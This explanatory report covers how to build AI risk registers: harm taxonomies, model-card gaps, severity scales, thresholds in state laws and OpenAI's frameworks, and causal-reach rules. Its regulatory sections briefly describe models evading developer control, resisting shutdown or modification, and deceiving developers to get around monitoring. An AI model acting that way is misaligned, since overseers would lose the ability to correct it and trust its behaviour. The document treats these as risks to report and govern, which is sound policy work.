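Suppose testers find that a new model can write malware that breaks into hospital networks. Under the repository's headings, this could be a "dangerous capability", a subdomain that concerns what a model can do and whose definition includes weapons development and cyber-offence. It could equally fall under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", which covers people using AI for these purposes. The harm to patients in an attack would be the same under either heading.

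A register with both headings could count those patients twice. It could also omit them if the safety team assumes the security team is handling attacks, while the security team assumes the safety team has removed the capability. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks span several domains. They put each risk under its most relevant heading, which prevents double counting in the database but leaves the coder to decide which heading is most relevant.

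*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a study of developers' documentation, used the language model GPT-4o to sort the repository's risks into the seven domains. GPT-4o matched the human coding 83% of the time, and many of the mismatches seemed defensible to the researchers. For example, one entry describes an ideal system that someone uses for a purpose its creators never intended. The repository files it under system safety, while GPT-4o chose malicious use.

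The repository defines "lack of transparency" as difficulty in understanding or explaining how an AI system makes decisions. It lists mistrust, trouble in holding anyone accountable, and errors that nobody can find or correct as possible results. Most of the damage comes from these results rather than from the lack of transparency itself. If a bank can't explain its lending model, for example, it may go on refusing loans to good customers for years because no one can see the mistake.

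One way to check whether something is a harm is to ask whether anyone would be worse off if it happened and nothing followed from it. An opaque model that nobody uses harms no one, but a customer whom the bank refuses, even correctly, might reasonably feel wronged if she can't find out why or challenge the decision. A register can list that inability as a harm, preferably under a name like "people cannot contest decisions", and keep "lack of transparency" as the source. Competitive dynamics, another of the repository's subdomains, is also mainly a cause of other risks.

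These overlaps arise partly because Slattery and colleagues adopted a definition of risk as the possibility of any unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. Both a dangerous capability and a death can fit that definition. It suits a collection of everything that others have called a risk, but it is too loose for a register whose entries must be added up or compared.

### Keeping harms and sources apart

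Gipiškis and colleagues propose separate lists of harms and of the characteristics of risk sources. They object that the repository's two taxonomies don't cleanly separate cause from effect, since a domain such as "AI system safety, failures and limitations" can also be a cause.

Their list of harms has two main branches. Direct harms come from what an AI system produces or does, and include financial damage, violent content and discrimination. Negative externalities come from building and running AI, such as the environmental cost of the energy it uses. Their other list describes a source along five dimensions:

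- whether the act behind it was intentional;
- whether a human, an AI or both triggered it;
- whether one part failed or several working parts combined badly;
- whether the AI was too capable or not capable enough;
- whether the risk emerged before or after deployment.

Each entry in a register then gets a harm and at least one source. For the voice company, the overdose would be recorded as "death or injury" from an unintentional failure of an AI that wasn't capable enough. The fraud would be recorded as "financial loss" from a human's intentional use of a very capable AI.

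Combining two lists can also uncover risks that neither would suggest alone. If the company writes four harms down the side of a page and five sources across the top, it has 20 boxes to consider. Most will be empty or obvious. But the box for weak security and financial loss should lead somebody to ask what a thief could do with the recordings, and so to think of the bank's voice check.

Listing sources and harms separately creates extra work and some arguments that nobody can settle. One source can cause several harms and one harm can have several sources, so someone has to update the links whenever either list changes. It can also be unclear which category something belongs in. Gipiškis and colleagues admit that an AI's generation of a falsehood could be called a capability for writing fiction or an inability to tell the truth. Their own list of harms includes cyberattacks and autonomous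 weapons, which are arguably causes of harm. They conclude that there is no obvious best way to organise risk sources and that a complete list matters more than a tidy one.

A list of harms alone is simpler. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sets out nine types of harm, from physical and psychological to political and environmental, with 69 specific harms beneath them. Volunteers from journalism, law, computer science and other fields helped draw up the list. It leaves out causes so that the public can understand it and so that it doesn't depend on any one technology. The volunteers tested it by labelling 39 real incidents, making over 1,000 separate judgments, and rewrote definitions where they disagreed. Nobody outside the group had tried it before publication.

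They also allow one incident to have several harms, and a register should too. A man who loses his savings to a scammer using an AI imitation of his daughter's voice suffers financially and probably psychologically, and he may stop answering her calls. A form with room for only one harm would record the financial loss and omit the others.

Sorting entries by harm makes sense for most registers, with the source in its own column but not classified along all five dimensions. Readers can then see what is at stake from the headings and filter by source to find what to fix. At the end, the drafter can go through the repository's 24 subdomains and check whether any missing from the register were left out for a good reason.

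### What developers leave out

Many developers publish a model card, a short document that explains what a model does and where it may fail. A company that buys or downloads a model might hope to fill in the register from its card. Rao and colleagues checked what these cards leave out.

In July 2024, the researchers collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Only 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections had no real information, including 52,983 that still held the website's template text asking the developer to fill them in. The remaining 9,668 cards mentioned risks 37,401 times, with much copying between cards. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them into the repository's seven domains, checked samples by hand, and removed duplicates, which left a catalogue of 2,863 risks.

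They then compared all the mentions, including the copies, with the AI Incident Database, which held 869 incidents in January 2025.

| Domain | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
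| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 2% |

The model cards fall short by far the most on malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The closest warning in the catalogue is that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces". This describes what the model can do but not who could be harmed, so it is little help to someone trying to prevent fraud.

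Developers may write this way because they test models in isolation, and a test can show that a model misreads long texts but not how a criminal will use it. Rao and colleagues think harms from misuse are hard for developers to foresee because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. That seems too generous to developers in some cases, since the maker of a voice-cloning tool could easily foresee its use in fraudulent phone calls.

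By contrast, the frameworks in the MIT repository, most of them by researchers, devoted 17% of their entries to malicious use, much closer to its share of incidents. Socioeconomic and environmental harm made up 18% of entries but 4% of incidents. The incident database relies on news reports, which are more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a slow fall in voice actors' pay, so this gap doesn't mean that researchers worry too much about the economy. The incident shares also give an offensive search result the same weight as a death.

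Hugging Face hosts models from hobbyists as well as large companies, and the comparison includes thousands of copied warnings, so the figures don't measure how well the leading AI companies document their products. But they do suggest that anyone who copies risks from a model card will find plenty about bias and errors, and will have to identify the risks of fraud with little help from the card.

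### Closed and open lists

A closed list names every type of harm that the register covers, while an open list allows any harm that meets a stated test. Closed lists make registers easy to compare, and an auditor can quickly see whether someone has skipped a heading. However, they leave out any harm that nobody had thought of when the list was written. Whether an open list includes such harms depends on how hard people look for them, and a company may not look very hard for a risk that would delay its product.

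The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice combines the two. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that regulators will presume that a company which follows it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code, is for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It deals with systemic risks, which are roughly those that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. Every provider who signs must assess four of them:

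- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The provider must also search for other risks. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples that include major accidents, discrimination, environmental damage, concentration of power and harm to "non-human welfare". It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and keeps those that are systemic. The Code provides a separate list of sources for this step, including offensive cyber capabilities, discriminatory bias and lack of explainability or transparency. A provider that follows the Code would therefore treat opacity as a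 possible source of systemic risk.

For each of the four named risks, the provider has to define measurable levels of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For a risk that the provider found in its own search, it may use other criteria if capability levels aren't suitable. This flexibility is reasonable, because it is easier to test whether a model can help to build a weapon than to define a level of capability at which power becomes too concentrated. But a risk outside the four may get a vaguer test as a result.

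Voice fraud is a common harm that a provider following the Code could leave out. Scams aimed at one family at a time don't fit well under harmful manipulation, so the provider would have to identify them in its own search. To count as systemic, the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A provider could argue that voice fraud fails the first test because much smaller models can already clone voices. Excluding it may be right for a code about the most advanced models, but a bank that copied the Code's list into its own register would wrongly omit voice fraud.

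This structure is worth copying, even with different contents. A bank could list the few harms it must always assess, with fraud near the top, and require a search for others before each major change to its systems. It should also record the harms it considered and rejected. Without that record, nobody could later tell whether the bank had searched carefully and found nothing or had not searched.

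### How splitting or merging types changes a limit

Many organisations set a limit for each type of risk, so how they divide risk into types affects how much risk they allow overall. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung describe a type of risk in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) as a group of scenarios with a similar impact, origin or other characteristic. They argue that, other things being equal, a narrower type should have a stricter limit because it makes up a smaller part of the total risk.

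Their example comes from American rocket launches. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to set separate limits for three dangers to the public: falling debris, the release of toxic substances, and the blast wave from an explosion. Each limit was 30 expected casualties per million launches. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 100 per million for all three combined.

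Koessler and colleagues note that the total hardly changed, since three times 30 is 90. But the new rule is looser for any single danger. Here are three invented launches, with expected casualties per million launches.

| Launch | Debris | Toxic release | Blast | Total | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 28 | 28 | 84 | Pass | Pass |
| B | 80 | 5 | 5 | 90 | Fail | Pass |
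| C | 130 | 5 | 5 | 140 | Fail | Pass |

Launch B passes because debris can now take up the share that toxic release and blast leave unused. Any launch that passes the old rule also passes the new one, because three dangers within their old limits can't add up to more than 90.

Launch C passes because of rounding. The FAA wrote the new limit with one significant figure, so a total of up to 149 in a million rounds down to 100 and is acceptable. ACTA, a company that commented on the proposal, objected that this raised the limit by half and that the difference was "real and significant". The FAA replied that nobody can estimate launch risk precisely enough for the difference to mean anything. For one SpaceX mission, two equally valid methods gave chances of failure that differed by about 40%. The agency also had other reasons for relaxing the rule, including the Air Force's experience of more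 than 5,000 launches. It kept a separate limit on the risk to any one person.

The FAA's argument about precision applies even more strongly to AI, where most risk estimates are far rougher than those for rockets. A register that treats 100 and 149 as different is probably more precise than its estimates justify. But always rounding in the company's favour is a choice about how much risk to accept, and the register should record it as one.

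Splitting a type can also loosen a rule. Suppose the hospital with the triage system decides that no type of error may cause more than 0.5 expected deaths or permanent injuries a year. Late treatment of sepsis causes 0.3. Suppose missed strokes and missed heart attacks also cause 0.3 each. If the hospital lists the three separately, all are within the limit. If it lists them together as "emergencies ranked as non-urgent", the total is 0.9 and the system fails. A manager who wanted to keep the system could make it pass by listing the errors separately.

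Open lists have a similar weakness, because each new type of harm adds its own allowance of risk. An AI developer that accepts a risk of 30 in a million from each of three types accepts about 90 in a million in total, and adding a fourth type raises this to about 120. The EU's Code guards against this by requiring providers to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately. The current American rule on the risk a launch poses to individuals names the same three dangers, and the FAA decides case by case whether to approve the risk from any other.

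There are still good reasons to split types. Koessler and colleagues point out that some kinds of risk have better data than others, so a developer might be able to set a numerical limit for deaths from cyberattacks but not for deaths from biological weapons. Different government departments may also hold the information about each type. The safest approach is to set the total allowance first and divide it among the types, so that adding a row to the register means taking some of the allowance from another. If the hospital divided a total of 0.5 equally among all the types of missed emergency, sepsis would get less than 0.2, and the triage system would need a better alarm before it could pass.

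## Setting a severity threshold

Once the voice company has chosen its headings, it could list hundreds of risks under them, from a stolen pension to a mispronounced surname. It can manage them by setting a severity threshold, which limits the register to risks that could cause at least a stated amount of harm, or by including every risk and rating each one in a severity column, as the hospital did when it scored the missed sepsis 4 out of 5.

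A column usually suits an organisation that manages its own system. The hospital can cope with 60 rows, and a fault that is mild today may need a higher rating after a model update. A threshold makes more sense when each entry triggers expensive work or a legal duty, or when the register covers so many systems that nobody could read it otherwise. A state, for example, can't ask AI developers for a safety plan against every possible wrong answer. But mistakes are harder to catch with a threshold, because a later reader can see and dispute a rating that is too low but can't see a risk that someone wrongly left out.

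People also use "threshold" for the most risk they will accept, which is how Koessler and colleagues use "risk threshold". They cite the British nuclear industry, where the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A plant's register should include risks on both sides of these limits. If the drafter entered only risks above the upper limit, nobody would be watching the risks just below it.

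### A scale for ten kinds of harm

The Delphi study needed one scale for 24 risks as different as fraud and environmental damage. The scale has five levels and covers ten areas of harm, four of which are shown below. MIT FutureTech sets out the full scale.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data | No impact, or minor violations |
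| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data of more than 1 million people, up to a society-wide loss of privacy | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
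| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | A total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other six areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, and human and civil rights. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely each level was over five years. An expert might put 50 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 20 on "catastrophic".

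If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to rate it at the highest severity level any of those harms reached. A cyberattack that cost $5 million and exposed the records of 2 million people would therefore count as severe because of the leak. This rule avoids adding up different kinds of harm, but it gives a risk that does substantial harm in all ten areas the same rating as one that does substantial harm in only one.

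### Where the scale goes wrong

The financial column has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues first started "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but a pilot test showed that this was too low, because estimates already put the damage from some risks above $10 billion a year. They raised the figure to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round it up or down, and the results don't show who did which. A drafter can avoid this by starting each band where the one below it ends, and by checking the boundaries after every edit.

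Making the columns equivalent is harder. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in, a regime that nobody could ever remove, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, yet both count as catastrophic. The matches are stranger at lower levels. A leak of 2 million customers' identifiable data is rated severe, one level above a fault that kills 50 people. Election interference and "clear to systemic discrimination" are both rated minor. The hiring tool that denies 30 disabled people a job every year could therefore rank below a software error that costs one company $2 million.

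Even the thresholds for deaths and dollars are inconsistent with each other. "Severe" starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which equates one death with $1 million. "Catastrophic" starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which equates one death with $100,000. This lower value per life in larger disasters is presumably unintended. It arises because "severe" covers a ten-thousandfold range of deaths but only a thousandfold range of losses.

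A drafter can check any scale by dividing the money by the deaths at each level and asking whether the resulting figure per death is defensible. Koessler and colleagues see an advantage in a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, because an organisation can then set the same limit for cyberattacks as for biological weapons and divide its safety budget consistently. A common unit works for risks that mostly kill people or cost money, but it doesn't help much with the loss of a democracy, because any figure for that would be invented.

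A register can also record how many people suffer separately from how badly each one suffers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that does this. Its scope runs from one person to nearly all future generations, and its severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A single score might give the same rating to two harms that the grid separates. For example, a fraud that takes a little money from everyone in a city would be local and endurable, while a wrongful decision that leaves one disabled woman permanently bedridden would be personal and crushing.

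### What the experts expected by 2030

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, assuming that organisations and governments add no further protections. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for concentration of power. With cost-effective protections, five risks remained above 10% (those three, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment), and every risk remained at 5% or more.

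The count of 18 is uncertain. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and they caution that small changes in the scale's anchors could move individual risks across it. Even if the scale stayed the same, false information, for example, could fall on either side of 10%, because its average of 12.8% has a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%.

If the researchers had kept the $10 billion anchor, an expert following the scale would have had to put nearly all 100 points on "catastrophic" for any risk that already does more damage than that. If they had chosen $1 trillion, risks whose harm is mainly financial would probably have dropped below 10%. The $100 billion anchor is fairly low, at about a thousandth of the world's annual output. Few people would consider a loss of that size as bad as a million deaths.

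The 18 figures also shouldn't be combined into an overall chance of at least one catastrophe, because some of the risks overlap, such as dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had a 10% chance, treating them as independent would give 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The study didn't include a question about the overall chance.

Participants in forecasting tournaments have given far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. That is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths, and financial losses don't count towards it. The respondents also differed. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Since the two groups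 answered different questions, these figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the people.

Grey and Segerie also set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 10% of the world's population, but they count people affected, not people killed. A cyberattack that locked 800 million people out of their bank accounts might qualify even if nobody died. Anyone who adds a published "chance of catastrophe" to a register therefore has to include the source's definition of catastrophe.

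### The figures in state law and at OpenAI

American state laws set the bar much lower. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to either of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A frontier model is roughly one of the largest general-purpose models. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

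- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices doesn't count as lost property, so a rogue model that wiped $50 billion off the stock market would not meet the financial test unless it also did other damage.

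The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures, single-incident rule and exclusion for shares. So does a pre-enactment version of Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted definition as virtually identical to those of California and New York. The Illinois law and New York's amended act take effect on 1 January 2027.

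The number 50 has no special scientific basis. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the figure as more than 100 people. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill, also uses 100 in its definition of "critical harm". These numbers are political decisions, but there may still be good reason to use one if the register exists to comply with the law that sets it.

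OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version of its policy on the most dangerous capabilities, sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet the company's legal obligations, defines catastrophic risk to include risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident, and says the *Preparedness Framework* may define the term differently. OpenAI's example mentions only deaths, so it differs slightly from California's law, which also covers serious injuries.

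The higher figure may change. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, still using the existing framework. Anyone who cites OpenAI's definition in a register should record the version and check for a new one.

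| Definition | People | Money | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" in California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | A single incident |
| "Severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | No stated period |
| "Catastrophic" in the Delphi study | More than 1 million killed | $100 billion or more | Five years |
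| Catastrophe in the forecasting tournaments | 800 million killed | None | Up to 2030, for the forecasts above |

A cyberattack that destroyed $50 billion of property would cause fifty times the loss set by the states' threshold, but it would fall short of OpenAI's threshold and within the gap in the Delphi scale. The definitions also weigh people against money very differently. Dividing each financial threshold by the matching number of people gives about $20 million per person in the state laws, roughly $100 million at OpenAI and $100,000 in the Delphi study. The laws and OpenAI's framework therefore give deaths much more weight relative to financial loss than the Delphi scale does.

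### Two million small frauds

Suppose criminals use cloned voices to steal $2,000 from each of 2 million people in a year. The victims lose $4 billion in total, four times the $1 billion figure in the state laws. But each fraud is a separate incident, and a single incident would need more than 500,000 such victims to pass $1 billion.

Lawyers could argue about what counts as one incident, since none of the three texts defines it. If one AI system placed all the calls on a single instruction, a regulator might treat the whole campaign as one incident. The case for doing so would be much weaker if hundreds of gangs each ran their own scam. Those scams would probably fall outside the definition anyway, because theft counts only when the model commits it without meaningful human oversight.

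Lawmakers have sensible reasons to count single incidents. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and a slow accumulation of frauds has no obvious day from which to count the 15. Investigators can also trace one event to one model more easily than a series of small ones. A register doesn't have these constraints, so its drafter can count harm per year or per person instead.

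The choice makes a large difference. The table compares the fraud with two other invented cases, using thresholds of $1 billion for an event or a year and $50,000 for one person. Figures that reach their threshold are in bold.

| Case | Largest event | Average year | Worst plausible year | Largest loss to one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice fraud against 2 million people | $2,000 | **$4 billion** | **$4 billion** | $2,000 |
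| A cyberattack, expected once in 20 years, that costs 30 million bank customers $50 each | **$1.5 billion** | $75 million | **$1.5 billion** | $50 |
| A benefits system that wrongly stops care payments to 40 disabled people | $60,000 | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | **$60,000** |

A threshold based on the worst plausible year catches both the fraud, which a per-event threshold misses, and the cyberattack, which an average-year threshold misses. An event that costs $1.5 billion in a day also costs at least that much in the year, so a drafter who uses the worst year doesn't need a separate per-event threshold at the same figure.

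The harm from the benefits system falls below both yearly figures, because forty people can't lose a billion dollars in care payments. It does pass a per-person threshold, so the register should use one alongside the yearly threshold and include any risk that passes either. A fixed sum per person is crude, though, since $2,000 is an annoyance to some people and several months' food to others. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for places with vulnerable groups, such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A register could similarly use a lower figure for people on low incomes.

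The unit can also be a single use. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be at most one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would average one such failure every hundred years. A chatbot that has a billion conversations a day, with the same failure rate per conversation, would average one failure a day. A developer who quotes a tiny risk per use should therefore multiply it by the number of uses before comparing it with any threshold.

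### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. Its concern about attention is reasonable. A safety committee that meets once a month with 400 entries to discuss may spend its time on complaints about tone and never reach the malware. Sorting the register by severity would put the malware first without deleting anything, but the committee would have to stick to that order.

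Grey and Segerie describe another argument, that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. A bank that loses money to a voice-cloning scam, by contrast, can change its checks the following week. The argument is a strong reason to include the worst risks even when they seem unlikely, but a much weaker reason to leave out smaller ones, unless those use up time or money that the worst risks need.

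A short register is also easier to manage well. A developer with ten entries can study each one in detail, test the controls and ask outside experts to check the work, but one with a thousand will probably fill in most rows by guesswork. However, there may be no known way to reduce some of the risks that pass a high threshold. The Delphi study measured how severe each risk was but not how feasible it would be to reduce, and Saeri and colleagues point out that a catastrophic risk with no known remedy may call for a different approach from a moderate one that is easy to fix. A register with a very high threshold could contain only the hardest problems and leave out easier improvements.

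### The case for a low threshold

Small failures can reveal faults that could later cause serious harm. If the voice tool reads "fifteen" as "fifty" in a novel, nobody is harmed, but the same fault in a medicine leaflet could kill a patient. Koessler and colleagues recommend using data on near misses and small-scale harm to work out which model capabilities could lead to unacceptable risks. A company that records only deaths would have none of this data before someone died.

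A company can't investigate every misread word, but it can limit the work by adding a minor fault to the register only when the same fault could plausibly cause something worse. The state laws do something similar for events that have already happened. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control that injures a single person, although the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts above 50 people. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

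Low thresholds are also fairer to small groups. Suppose 30 people in a country have a rare disease and a dosing system gives all of them a fatal overdose. Every patient with the disease would die, but the disaster would still fall below a threshold of 50 deaths. Treating everyone equally is a good reason to rank a disaster that kills 60 people above one that kills 30, but it doesn't justify leaving the smaller one out of the register, because then nobody would be responsible for preventing it.

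Some harms are hard to count. The state laws count only deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so an AI system that helped a government rig an election peacefully could fall outside their definition of catastrophic risk. A register can describe such harms in words, as the Delphi study did for democracy and civil rights. Words such as "major" and "widespread" may leave a company room to argue that its case is milder. Specifying how many people lost a right, for how long, and whether they can get it back leaves less room for argument.

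A low threshold with a severity column is usually better for a hospital or a company with a few systems. A government that wants to track only catastrophes needs a high threshold, but it should keep a separate list of smaller incidents that could be early signs of a catastrophe.

### How likelihood enters

Severity is only half of risk. Imagine one AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and another that reliably overcharges 200,000 people by $500 each. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the loss:

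- Rare disaster: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.
- Common overcharge: 200,000 × $500 = $100 million a year.

The expected losses are equal, and an insurer with enough money and enough similar policies might treat them almost alike, but most people responsible for public safety would not. A country can refund the overcharged customers, while a $100 billion disaster might bankrupt whoever was supposed to pay for it. The estimate for the disaster is also less reliable. The company can find the overcharge in its accounts, but the 1 in 1,000 is somebody's judgment, and if the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $1 billion rather than $100 million.

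Regulators can express a preference for avoiding large accidents with an F/N diagram, which Koessler and colleagues describe as a graph of the number of deaths against their frequency. A limit based only on expected deaths would allow an accident that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years and one that kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 years, since both average 0.01 deaths a year. A stricter limit on large accidents might allow the second only once in 10 million years. Choosing between these limits requires a judgment about how much worse it is for many people to die at once, and a register should state that judgment openly.

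Many registers multiply ranks instead, as the hospital did with its scores out of 5. The results can be badly misleading when each level of severity is many times worse than the one below. Suppose a company uses the Delphi scale and its lowest likelihood score means a chance of about 1%. A $100 billion catastrophe with that likelihood scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a near-certain loss of $9,000 also scores 5 × 1 = 5, although the expected losses are $1 billion and about $9,000.

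Averaging the ranks causes a similar problem. In the Delphi study, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities both had a mean severity of 3.49, although the experts gave the first a 16.6% chance of catastrophe and the second 21.5%. In a more extreme case, a risk with a 50% chance of being negligible and a 50% chance of being catastrophic has the same mean, 3, as one that is certain to be substantial.

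*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as powers of ten, when there is too little data for precise estimates. Powers of ten also simplify the arithmetic, because multiplying them only requires adding their exponents. For example, a loss of about 10^11 dollars with a yearly probability of about 10^−3 has an expected cost of about 10^8 dollars a year. A drafter can therefore add the severity and probability ranks, as long as each step in both columns stands for a factor of ten.

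Likelihood also matters when deciding which risks to include in the register. A threshold based on severity alone would admit almost every AI system, because almost any system could conceivably cause enough harm. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers who consider only whether a capability could cause large-scale harm may set limits that are too strict, because criminals may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. The state laws deal with this by requiring a risk to be "foreseeable and material".

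It is safer to admit any severe risk for which someone can give a credible account of how it would happen, and to use likelihood afterwards to decide what to work on first. Admitting risks by expected loss alone would be a mistake, because anyone could remove a catastrophe from the register by changing a guess at its probability from one in a thousand to one in a million, and nobody could prove them wrong. If likelihood only affects priority, the entry will still be there to correct when an estimate turns out to be a thousand times too low.

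## Deciding how far along the causal chain to go

A register's causal reach is the maximum number of steps it allows between the AI system and a harm. Severe and credible harms can be many steps away. Suppose a criminal gang uses a language model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. An ambulance takes a heart attack patient to another hospital 40 minutes away, and he dies. The first hospital pays a ransom and closes its maternity ward to cover the cost. Two years later, a woman in labour has to travel for an hour, and her baby suffers brain damage on the way. The model played some part in both harms.

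### The but-for test

Lawyers often start with the but-for test, which Koessler and colleagues put as "but for the model, would the harm have occurred?" They treat a yes as a reason to leave the harm out. If the gang couldn't have written the malware without the model, the patient's death stays in the register, but so do the baby's injury and a burglary by a porter who lost his job when the ward closed. A company whose model has millions of users could keep listing harms like these indefinitely.

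Koessler and colleagues discuss the objection that general-purpose models, like electricity, have so many consequences that developers can't foresee them all and shouldn't have to prevent them. They reply that criminal law and compensation law face the same problem, and that causing a harm isn't enough by itself for liability there either. Regulators therefore have to specify which effects count, and might consider how bad the harm is and whether somebody could intervene effectively later. In the hospital example, a health ministry could have paid to keep the maternity ward open, so the model developer's register can reasonably stop at the patient's death.

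The test also leaves out some harms it should include. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, give the example of a man who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that the man would have fallen ill without working at that mine. Some courts would hold all five owners liable, because otherwise nobody would be. Similarly, if the gang could have used either of two equally good models, the malware attack fails the but-for test for both.

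### Three rules and four cases

Two other rules are narrower. A material contribution rule includes a harm if the AI system played a substantial part in it, even if other causes did too. A first-order rule includes only harm that stems directly from developing, deploying or using AI. It would include harm to users and harm by malicious actors, but not harm to workers whom AI displaces. Koessler and colleagues, who offer the first-order rule as an example, warn that the lines can be blurry.

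The table applies all three rules to invented cases.

| Case | But-for | Material contribution | First-order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang uses a model to write malware that shuts a hospital | In only if the gang couldn't have done it otherwise | In if the model did a substantial part of the work | In |
| A deepfake (a realistic AI forgery) shows a candidate taking a bribe, and she loses by 2,000 votes | In only if it changed enough votes | In if many voters saw and believed it | The deception is in; the lost election is arguable |
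| A call centre replaces 300 staff with a chatbot | In | In | Out |
| A data centre runs on electricity from gas | The emissions are in; any particular flood is out | Probably out for one data centre; arguable for the industry | In |

For the deepfake to pass the but-for test, somebody would have to show that it moved just over 1,000 voters from the candidate to her rival. Nobody can rerun the election without the deepfake, so a drafter who cares about elections should choose another rule. Under a first-order rule, it seems sensible to include the lost election, because the forger was trying to cause it, but to leave out what the new government does in office.

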